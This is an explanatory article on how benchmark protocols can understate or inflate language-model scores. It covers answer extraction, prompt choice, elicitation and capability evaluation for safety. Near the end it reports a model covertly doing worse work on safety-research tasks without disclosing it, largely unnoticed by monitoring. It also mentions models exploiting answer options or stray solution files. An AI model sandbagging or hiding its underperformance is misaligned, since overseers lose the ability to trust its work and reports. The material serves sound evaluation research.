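# How standard tests understate what language models can do, and how to measure it better

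## What a benchmark score is made of, and how it can come out too low

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, one word-piece (a token) at a time. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with reference answers or automatic checks, for scoring these models. The scores are usually percentages. Developers advertise with them, and governments consult them when they consider new rules.

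A benchmark score depends on both the model and the evaluation protocol, which is every choice in the test other than the model and the questions: the wording around each question, the permitted length of the reply, the tools available, and the method of finding and marking the answer. Several research groups report that common protocols give scores below what the models can do. For instance, *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that traditional evaluation methods often underestimate models. Other groups have found scores that are too high. Judging between these findings requires knowing the steps that lead from a question to a score.

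### From question to percentage

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity tests, write the process as a nested formula:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

S is the score and m is the model. The other letters stand for stages of the test, from the innermost part of the formula outwards: D is the dataset, P the prompt specification, I the inference (running the model), E the extraction and scoring of answers, and A the aggregation of the marks. An invented school problem can illustrate all five stages. Ana buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen for $6. How much does she pay?

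The dataset, D, contains this question and its reference answer, 18. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that calculates correctly gets no credit.

At stage P, the test software inserts the question into a prompt template, which has fixed wording and layout. A template may specify the form of the last line or put a few solved examples before the question ("few-shot" prompting). Even simple tests have no single agreed template. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, and the four software libraries compared in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* all present it differently. Only two of them ask the model to think step by step, which invites a chain of thought (reasoning the model writes out before its final answer).

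Stage I is the run. The evaluator sets a token budget, which is the maximum amount of text the model may process or produce on a task, and a temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The default temperatures in Epoch AI's four libraries range from 0 to 1. If the model works as an agent, for example to repair faulty software, this stage also includes a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For Ana's shopping, the model might write, "The notebooks cost $12. With the pen, that makes $18.00."

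In stage E, answer extraction finds the model's intended final answer in its output, and marking compares that answer with the reference. If the extraction rule accepts only a number that follows the marker "####", the reply about Ana scores zero because it has no marker. A rule that takes the last number in the reply will find 18.00, but the reply will be marked correct only if the marking code treats 18.00 and 18 as equal. An evaluator can also use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. A correct answer marked wrong is a false negative, and a wrong answer marked correct is a false positive.

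Multiple-choice tests can be scored without having the model write a reply. In likelihood scoring, the software computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. Generative scoring instead has the model write a reply and grades the answer found in it.

The last part, A, is the averaging. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, has 57 subjects of unequal size, and one can average over all the questions or over the 57 subject scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that this choice changes the result by several percentage points.

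### Two ways to lose a right answer

A model can write the right answer and get no credit because the extraction or marking fails, which is a false negative. It can also fail to give a right answer it was capable of giving, because the protocol left it no room to or never prompted it to. This second problem is a failure of elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, compute or training to bring out a model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that without effective elicitation evaluators can miss capabilities that a model has but does not display under default settings.

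In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran an experiment on each cause. Every experiment used the same small open model, Qwen3-8B, and the same benchmark, the 1,319 school math word problems in the GSM8K test set.

Verma generated one set of replies and scored it with three different answer-extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Accepting only a number after the "####" marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because in some replies it picked up a number from the middle of the working. The gap of almost 36 points between rules doesn't show how many correct answers the rules marked wrong, because Verma did not run a verifier that recognises equivalent answers, and a last-number rule can also pick the right number by luck.

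For elicitation, Verma changed only the maximum length of the reply. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model scored 93.18%. With a limit of eight, every reply hit the limit and the model scored 0.08%, which is one problem in the whole set. Verma grants that a change of this size is unusual, and nobody would choose eight tokens for a word problem on purpose. But short limits suited older tasks whose answers were a single label, and an evaluator who accepts the software's default may use one without noticing.

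Wording can have a similar effect. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. In a "cloze" format, where the software scores the text of each possible answer as a continuation of the question, the model got 72.4%. When it had to pick from lettered options in the prompt, it got 26.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. From the model's completions, Biderman and colleagues concluded that it was failing to follow the lettered format, regardless of its knowledge of science. Newer models seem much less sensitive to wording, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with only 198 questions.

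False negatives and weak elicitation look the same in a table of scores. An evaluator who has kept the model's outputs can tell them apart by regrading those outputs, by hand or with a better rule, which recovers the false negatives. To get answers the model never wrote, the evaluator has to run it again under a different protocol.

Most real tests probably contain some of each, along with a few errors in the model's favour. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 questions, and the model can solve 80 of them if it has room to reason, but the protocol allows only a one-word reply.

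| Step (invented example) | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can solve, given room to reason | | 80 |
| Right answers lost to the one-word limit | −8 | 72 |
| Right answers that the extraction rule fails to read | −7 | 65 |
| Wrong answers marked correct | +2 | 67 |

The reported score is 67. A human marker who checked all 100 outputs would change it to 72, by restoring seven correct answers and removing two false positives. Further marking would not recover the other eight points needed to reach the correct score of 80. The false positives also hide part of the loss. If there were fifteen of them instead of two, the reported score would be 80, which would be correct only by coincidence.

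### The argument that scores understate ability

Put as an argument, the case against standard tests has three premises.

1. A score is a joint product of the model and the protocol.
2. Common protocols lose correct answers, or withhold what the model needs in order to produce them.
3. These losses outweigh the errors that inflate scores.

Therefore scores understate ability.

Experiments like Verma's make Premise 1 hard to dispute. It was already clear in 2022, when *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues) reported that one model's accuracy on one task varied from 30% to 80% depending on the details of the prompt.

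Premise 2 needs more care because of the word "common". An eight-token limit proves that a protocol can make a score far too low, but we can infer little from it about how often the protocols in everyday use do this, or how much they lower current models' scores. Both have to be measured, one stage of the test at a time.

Premise 3 is the contested one. A careful marker can find the false positives in the invented example, but other inflation leaves no trace in the marking. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes current scores as a mixture of generalisation, memorised test content and reliance on surface patterns, and compares the model to a student who has, in some cases, received the full question set before the exam. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without showing them the answer options before they reasoned.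 Recent reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options, and sometimes scored much higher with them than on open-ended versions of the same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names loopholes in the test environment as another source of inflation, such as solution files left where the model could find them. In all these cases the answer is right, but the model reached it without the ability the evaluator wanted to measure.

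So the full sum has one more term than the table above:

reported score = ability − answers lost to weak elicitation − false negatives + false positives + right answers reached without the ability

Premise 3 means that the two subtractions are larger than the two additions. There is no obvious reason for this to be true of every test. Newly written problems with free answers and a strict extraction rule leave a lot of room for the subtractions and little for the additions. The reverse is probably true of old multiple-choice questions that have been on the internet for years. Elicitation can also inflate a score, because an evaluator who tunes the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions.

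### Why fixed templates and mechanical marking became standard

Rigid protocols were an answer to real difficulties, beginning with what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. People can word the same answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are the very things under test. Human experts can do the marking, but slowly and at great expense. The cheap way out is to shrink the range of possible answers until a simple program can check them, either by turning the question into multiple choice or by comparing strings of characters with the reference. (Answer matching, where the evaluator asks the question without options and uses a language model to check the free answer against a reference answer, accepts the circularity instead.)

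Many popular benchmarks predate models that answer by writing text, so they came with no official code for testing such models, and each laboratory improvised its own. EleutherAI's *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*, first archived on 2 September 2021, gave laboratories a shared evaluation harness, the software that carries out an evaluation protocol. Each task in this harness specifies the source of the questions, the prompt template, the type of request to the model, and the rules for processing outputs and calculating the score. Researchers who name the task and the software version therefore specify most of the protocol, and others can repeat the test.

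The remaining motive was to treat models equally. When Liang and colleagues at Stanford University built the benchmark suite HELM in 2022, they found that language models had on average been tested on only 17.9% of its core tests. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model were not tested on any of the same datasets in their original papers. Even when two models had been tested on the same questions, one might have had extra training on the task and the other only a prompt. HELM ran 30 models on the same tests with the same five-example prompts, which raised the average coverage to 96%. Liang and colleagues wanted to study the model rather than a system built around it for one task, so they adapted every model to the task in the same way.

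The scale of the testing made a more individual approach difficult. HELM took 4,939 runs and about 17.4 million queries, which cost $38,001 for the commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time for the open ones. Marking that many replies by hand was impractical, and searching for the best prompt for each model on each test would have multiplied the cost. Cost still matters. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

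Liang and colleagues chose simple, generic prompts for HELM because they wanted to encourage models that respond to plain language. They wrote that more sophisticated prompting, including chain of thought, would certainly produce stronger results, and they conceded that a model that does poorly under HELM's uniform conditions may do well under others.

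## Deciding what the score should stand for

An evaluator has to decide what a score should estimate before anyone can say that it is too low. HELM's scores come from plain, uniform prompts, so they may be about right as estimates of what an ordinary user gets from a plain request, but they are almost certainly too low as estimates of the most an expert could get out of the same model.

### Best, average and worst over prompts

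Suppose an evaluator has a set of prompts that all ask for the same task in different words. Let s(p) be the share of questions that the model answers correctly under prompt p. The evaluator might want any of these:

- the best attainable performance, which is the maximum of s(p) over the prompts
- the average performance over reasonable prompts, which is the mean of s(p)
- the performance that holds under every prompt, which is the minimum of s(p)

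In an invented example, a model answers ten questions under each of three prompts.

| Prompt (invented example) | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 80% |
| B | 1 to 5, and 9 | 60% |
| C | 2 to 4, and 10 | 40% |

The maximum is 80%, the mean 60% and the minimum 40%. But the model gets only questions 2, 3 and 4 right under all three prompts, so someone who needs answers that stay correct however the question is worded can count on 30%. Every question has at least one prompt that works, so a user who could switch prompts between questions and recognise a right answer would reach 100%. A report of a "best" or "worst" score should therefore state whether it compares whole-test scores or takes the best or worst result on each question.

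Nobody can try every prompt, but a random sample of reasonable prompts gives a fair estimate of the mean score. The best score in the sample is, luck aside, only a lower bound on the best attainable score, because an untried prompt may score higher. An untried prompt may also score lower than the worst one in the sample.

Different users need different summaries, as Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argued in *State of What Art?* (2024). A developer who builds one product around one fixed prompt should compare models by their maximum, because she can pick the prompt that suits each model. A laboratory presenting a new model should report the mean, which one lucky prompt barely moves. For a platform with many tasks and visible prompts, they proposed a combined score:

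combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − mean))

The second factor shrinks as the gap between the best and the average prompt grows. They did not define a minimum.

To see how much the choice matters, Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, ten of them simple word puzzles from a benchmark called LMENTRY and 15 from the harder BIG-bench Hard. They checked the rewrites by hand, which left about 240 valid versions of each LMENTRY instruction and 175 of each BIG-bench Hard one. They then tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions per version. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of equivalent instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b tied for the highest maximum score, with 74% on its best version of the instruction, but its mean across all versions was 17%. Its combined score is about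 0.32.

In their smaller experiment with four older OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction scored higher than the estimated average over all the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, so the standard score usually overstated average performance. For the model davinci, the advantage averaged 21 points. But the standard score understated the models' best performance, since the original instructions scored below the estimated maximum. For text-davinci-002, Mizrahi and colleagues found wordings that took accuracy above 90% on eight of the ten tasks.

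I would not assume these gaps are the same size in current models. The models tested are several generations old, and BIG-bench used exact string matching to score answers, so some prompts may have scored badly only because they produced right answers in the wrong format. The best prompt's score also depends partly on luck. If 200 prompts each had a true accuracy of 50% and each was tested on its own 100 questions, the best score would average about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the winning prompt on fresh questions.

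Running hundreds of prompts is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe a cheaper method, PromptEval, which borrows a statistical model from school testing. The model gives each prompt a helpfulness θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If θ and β are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if θ is larger by 1, the chance is 73%. The evaluator runs a small sample of prompt-and-question pairs, balanced so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often. PromptEval fits θ and β to the results, predicts the outcomes of the remaining pairs, and combines real and predicted outcomes into an estimated score for each prompt. Sorting these scores gives the whole distribution.

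On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates with the compute of two ordinary runs. Across their experiments, it took the compute of two to four. They read the 95% quantile (the score that the top 5% of prompts exceed) as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. The 5% quantile is a workable substitute for the minimum, which a single broken prompt can reduce to zero. Estimating the extremes takes more runs than estimating the median, so the method saves the least compute for an evaluator who cares about the best or worst case.

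They also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. The choice of template made little difference to the average score over MMLU's 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, scores under the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. The score on the one subject a buyer cares about can therefore change with the template even when the overall average is steady.

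More recent models show a similar pattern. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models under ordinary changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request), such as asking for only the option letter or asking for caution. The standard deviation of a model's overall score across these prompts ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. The least steady model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had an above-median mean of 67.27%, but its standard deviation on MMLU-Pro alone was 11.07 points. For software that calls a model many times in a row, Song and colleagues recommend narrowing the choice to steady models first, then comparing their means.

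### Best, average and worst over attempts

Even with a fixed prompt, a model may answer differently each time, so the same choice comes up again with repeated attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each of k independent attempts, then:

- the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- the average success rate is p
- the probability that every attempt succeeds is p^k

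For the same model on the same problem, with p = 20% and five attempts, these come to 67%, 20% and 0.03%.

The 67% is the right figure when there is a reliable way to identify a successful answer. For example, a programmer with a reliable set of tests can generate five programs and keep one that passes. For a user who asks once and cannot check the answer, the right figure is 20%. The 0.03% matters to a company whose software must handle the same kind of request correctly every time without supervision, and consistency tests are based on the same idea.

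The arithmetic holds for one problem, but evaluators can go wrong by applying it to a benchmark average. Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark because it always solves 20 of the 100 questions and never solves the other 80. Five attempts at each question then give 20% on all three measures. The figures would be 67% for at least one success and 0.03% for five successes only if the model had a 20% chance of solving every question. The evaluator has to run the repeats to find out which case applies.

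Counting the best of several attempts also rewards guessing. A program that chooses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. That 76% doesn't measure knowledge of the subject, which raises the question of when a success or a failure is evidence about ability.

### Abilities that a system does not show

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) brought this distinction to machine learning with two cases from the study of other minds.

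Babies seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. When psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. Their everyday behaviour hides this knowledge, because they control their hands poorly and drop even their favourite toys.

The other case had the opposite result. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers removed that obstacle by teaching a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. His failure is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because his vocal tract can't explain it.

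*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) sorts such obstacles for language models into three kinds. The first is an extra demand of the task. A model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but still do badly when a prompt asks which sentence is better English, because judging sentences on request is a further skill. The second is a limit on computation, such as a ban on writing out intermediate steps. The third is interference inside the network, where memorised answers disrupt a general method for solving the same problem.

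They complain that language model researchers use the distinction almost only to explain away successes. They also describe a comparison on nested sentences in which people received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

With enough ingenuity, an evaluator can explain away any failure by blaming an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over models that solved letter puzzles with the normal alphabet but did worse with a shuffled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Whether counting is an obstacle to the ability or part of it depends on how one defines reasoning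 by analogy, and no score can settle that. But the defenders' explanation can be tested, because it implies that the models will improve once they can count reliably. An evaluator has little reason to accept an explanation that has no such testable implication.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They do not assume that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to add, for example, if adding is the best explanation of its output. To test this, they suggest checking whether the output changes when the sum changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

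The condition about trying excludes answers that are correct by accident. If a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, its answer of 57 is correct. But the model would still answer 57 if the prompt asked for 24 + 34, so it was not adding.

### One odd prompt

A model that succeeds only under one strange prompt is a hard case for these accounts. Suppose a model fails at two-digit addition under 99 ordinary prompts but gets 95% of a long list of new sums right when the prompt begins with a line from a shipping ledger.

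On Firestone's account, the ordinary prompts may be getting in the model's way, and the ledger line may help it as the puppet show helped the babies. But psychologists had independent reason to think that babies have clumsy hands. Nobody has yet said what the 99 prompts obstruct, so the comparison only suggests a hypothesis.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model seems to count as able to add, since one set of conditions is enough. Their test gives a less clear result. One of their examples of a harmless rewording replaces "what is 23 + 34?" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34?", but this model fails as soon as the prompt changes, so a strict reading of the test would discount all its successes. It would be sensible to keep the ledger line the same and vary what follows it. If the answers change correctly with the numbers and stay correct when "+" becomes "plus", the model is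 adding. This would also show whether the ledger line happened to contain the answers.

Millière and Rathkopf would look for the cause. Ledgers may lead the model to write out its carrying digit by digit. If so, the ordinary prompts were limiting its computation, and any prompt that asks for written steps should work as well. If researchers find no such explanation, Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining the network's internal workings.

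On balance, the model can add if its successes hold up on new sums and the prompt doesn't do any of the addition for it. The claim should include the condition "with the ledger prompt", because readers would otherwise expect the model to add when asked normally.

Other definitions of capability give the opposite answer. Song and colleagues define it as expected performance over a range of reasonable protocols, and if the model scores zero under the 99 ordinary prompts, its average over all 100 is below 1%. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test conditions. The disagreement is mostly about whether "capability" should mean the maximum score or the mean. A shop using the model to add up customers' bills should go by the mean, while someone worried about misuse should go by the maximum, because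 once one person finds the odd prompt, others can copy it.

### Why failures prove less than successes

If having an ability means that there are suitable conditions under which a model succeeds, then one fair success shows that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that the conditions of that test weren't suitable. A success is fair if it is reliable and doesn't come from guessing, memorised answers or hints in the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf rightly treat both successes and failures as evidence that later findings can overturn. However, an evaluator can check a suspicious success directly, for example with new questions, whereas checking a failure means trying other protocols with no clear point at which to stop.

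Repeated failures to elicit an ability are evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger when each attempt is more likely to reveal the ability if it exists. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and that each serious attempt would reveal the ability, if present, 30% of the time. After five independent failures, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 14%. If each attempt would reveal the ability only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are rarely independent, since five similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason. Still, the example gives evaluators a reason to report what they tried alongside a low score.

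### The same protocol for all, or the best for each

An evaluator comparing models also has to decide whether to run them all under one protocol, as HELM did with its prompts, or to look for the protocol that suits each model best.

Harding and Sharadin argue for testing each model with the protocol that works best for it. Models differ in architecture and training, so the same conditions are unlikely to hold them all back equally, and even a neutral-looking prompt may handicap one model more than another. The MMLU experiments by Maia Polo and colleagues give this argument some support, since they found no prompt templates that consistently worked better across models.

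However, searching for the best protocol costs money, and the winner may be the model whose testers searched hardest. A company comparing its own model with a rival's knows much more about how to prompt its own. One compromise is to give every model the same number of candidate prompts and the same budget for trying them, then do the final run on questions that weren't used in the search.

Scores from a shared prompt and scores from each model's best prompt are useful for different decisions. Suppose model X scores 70% with the shared prompt and 72% with its best one, while model Y scores 62% and 80%. A company that wants to swap models inside an existing product without rewriting its prompts should buy X, but one that will spend a month tuning its prompts should buy Y. A table that gives only one kind of score would mislead one of these companies.

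### When safety depends on a low score

An understated score does the most harm when someone relies on the model being unable to do something. For example, a developer may argue that its model needs no special safeguards because the model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. In that case, the score should estimate the best performance a determined attacker could get, which may be far higher than the average over ordinary prompts. If the test misses an ability, the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

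Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a test that marks every refusal as a failure can give a misleadingly low score. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves what it could do if it tried unchanged. They point out that adversarial prompts can get around this training and that a little further training can undo it. Similarly, a filter that blocks harmful replies may stop a product from delivering a dangerous answer, but the model inside can still produce one, and anyone who steals the model can run it without the filter.

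The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation on models that pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Their elicitation must minimise the risk of missing a capability, through methods such as more compute, better scaffolds and tools, further training, and prompt engineering. Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and test it with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use.

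Developers have written similar rules for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate everything the expected adversary could get out of a model, using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, testers were to use models without the safety training that could hide a capability, and to allow for the scaffolds, further training and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have.

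If testers only have to match what a realistic attacker could do, the search for the model's highest score has an end point, but someone still has to judge who the attackers are and how much they can spend. The developer usually makes that judgement, and it can release the model sooner if the score is low. An outside reviewer therefore needs to know which prompts, tools and training the testers tried, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

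A model may also underperform by something like its own choice. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause.

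## Choosing the prompt

A prompt template fixes up to five things: the instruction, the labels on any answer options, the worked examples, whether the model may reason before answering, and the form of the answer. Here is the earlier problem about Ana's shopping in three invented templates.

| Template | Text sent to the model |
|---|---|
| Letter only | Ana buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen for $6. How much does she pay? A. $10 B. $18 C. $22 D. $30. Reply with one letter. |
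| Reasoning first | Ana buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen for $6. How much does she pay? Work through the problem, then give the total on a last line that begins "Answer:". |
| Answer field first | Ana buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen for $6. How much does she pay? Reply only in JSON: {"answer": number, "reason": text} |

A model writes its reply from left to right. With the letter-only template, it has to reach 18 without writing anything down and then match 18 to the letter B. "Reasoning first" lets it write out the multiplication before it gives a total. The JSON template (a notation programs use to exchange labelled fields) puts the reasoning field after the answer field, so the model can only explain an answer it has already given. Swapping the two fields would fix this.

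### How each part can lower a score

An instruction can leave out something the model needs. In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for enforcing output formats, reviewed the prompts from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). One told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning that the reply should be in JSON. Kurt suggests asking whether a reasonably well-informed person could answer correctly from the prompt alone.

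When options are labeled with letters, the model must also match its answer to a letter. GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the ARC test described earlier required this step.

Worked examples can misrepresent the task. One of Tam and colleagues' tasks asks the model to join the last letters of four names, but the example in the prompt had only two names. Kurt replaced it with a four-name example and reran Llama-3-8B. The score rose from 35% to 65% under a strict answer-extraction rule, but only from 61% to 66% under a more forgiving one. The better example seems mainly to have taught the model the expected answer format.

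Examples can also stop a model from reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answers to GSM8K's school maths problems, but 43.7% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and most of these contained reasoning. When the prompt first showed five questions with bare answers, the share of long replies fell to 4.0% and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. When the researchers instead began each answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning with or without examples, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

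The two remaining parts, permission to reason and the answer format, have the largest reported effects.

### Five ways to prompt the same models

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a fixed prompt lowers scores on HELM, an established test suite. They ran six models on three general and four medical benchmarks, changing only the prompting method. The first method was HELM's own prompt, with no examples and no chain of thought. The second put the same instruction in the layout used by DSPy, a software library that assembles prompts from parts. The third added a request to reason step by step. The last two used automatic optimisers, BFRS and MIPROv2, to search for a better prompt.

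Average accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the optimised prompts.

| Model | HELM prompt | New layout | Chain of thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
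| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 12.6 points from its best prompt. The only reasoning model, o3 Mini, gained 2.3.

When each model had its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than six ahead. Some of the other changes are within the margin of error. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini by 35.3% to 34.7%, effectively a tie. But Claude had been 13 points behind with HELM's prompt, and asking the models to reason removed almost all of that apparent difference in ability.

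Both optimisers work by trial and error. BFRS first runs the model on training questions and keeps the replies that score well as possible worked examples. It then draws random sets of up to three examples and measures the model's accuracy on separate validation questions with each set in the prompt. After 16 trials it returns the best set. MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions, based on a summary of the data and the results so far. Over 13 trials, it uses earlier results to predict which combinations of instruction and examples are promising, and tests those next.

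Each optimiser therefore took its examples from the training questions and used the validation questions to choose the best prompt, and the reported score came from HELM's test questions. Aali and colleagues state that neither optimiser had access to the test questions. Their counts for GPQA are puzzling because they list 448 questions for training and validation and 446 for testing, but the main version of the benchmark has only 448 in total. Any overlap could have helped only the optimised prompts, because the plain chain-of-thought prompt involved no search.

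Searching can also make a prompt worse. MMLU-Pro had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, and the prompt that MIPROv2 chose for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, against 64.7% for HELM's prompt and 68.5% for plain chain of thought.

About five of the six points of average improvement came with chain of thought. Aali and colleagues tested this more directly on MedCalc-Bench by keeping the instructions and examples the same and switching only the reasoning on or off. Qwen3 4B's average rose from 8.7% without reasoning to 21.7% with it, and GPT-4o's rose from 19.9% to 26.8%. These gains may understate the benefit of reasoning, because the study limited replies to under 200 tokens, which is tight for written calculations.

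The gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting also depends on the subject. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which analyzed more than 100 papers and ran new tests on 14 models, found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, answering directly was almost as accurate as using CoT unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

### Models that reason without being asked

If a better prompt helps mostly by letting the model reason, it should help less with models that reason by default. The results for o3 Mini fit this, since its whole gain came with the new layout and asking it to reason step by step added nothing. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) likewise found that such requests gave reasoning models only marginal benefits, while responses took 20% to 80% longer.

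The study by Ariel and colleagues helps explain why. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on 398 competition maths problems with its reasoning mode switched off. Chain of thought improved its score by only 2.7 points over a prompt that asked for the final answer without working, but the model still wrote long replies to 79% of the questions under that second prompt. When the researchers started the answer themselves and cut it off after 16 tokens, the gain from chain of thought rose to 16.0 points. The first comparison understated how much reasoning helped because the model mostly reasoned under both prompts.

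An answer-only template therefore no longer compares models fairly, because a model that ignores the instruction can outscore an equally able one that follows it. Stricter wording doesn't solve this, since the 29 open models still wrote long replies to a third of the GSM8K questions when told not to show working under any circumstances. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so a template that doesn't mention reasoning probably lowers those models' scores much less than it lowered the scores of the models in the HELM study.

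Automatic optimisation also seems to help strong models less, though the evidence is thinner. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash with reasoning on and found no significant gain. Many of the comparisons used only 20 test examples, too few to rule out a useful improvement. The test on 190 GPQA-Diamond questions is more convincing. Five prompting methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model reads the failures and rewrites the prompt, accepted no rewrites in 28 rounds.

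*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) found that optimising the prompt raised GPT-5.5's score from 52% to 57% on a set of 40 cases and from 61% to 67% on a set of 49, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four of eight models showed no significant gain on chess puzzles, but Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved enough to overtake two models that had started ahead of it.

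Yang and Li report one large exception, in which GEPA raised gpt-6's score on a financial analysis task by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the two scores they print, 0.704 and 0.891, imply 0.19). They attribute about a quarter of the 0.14 to rules in the new prompt that copied the marking scheme, which GEPA had inferred from feedback on failed answers, and the rest to better instructions for the task. So a strong model can still lose marks because the prompt leaves out the marking criteria. Whether an evaluator should include them depends on whether working them out is part of the test.

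### Do strict formats hurt reasoning?

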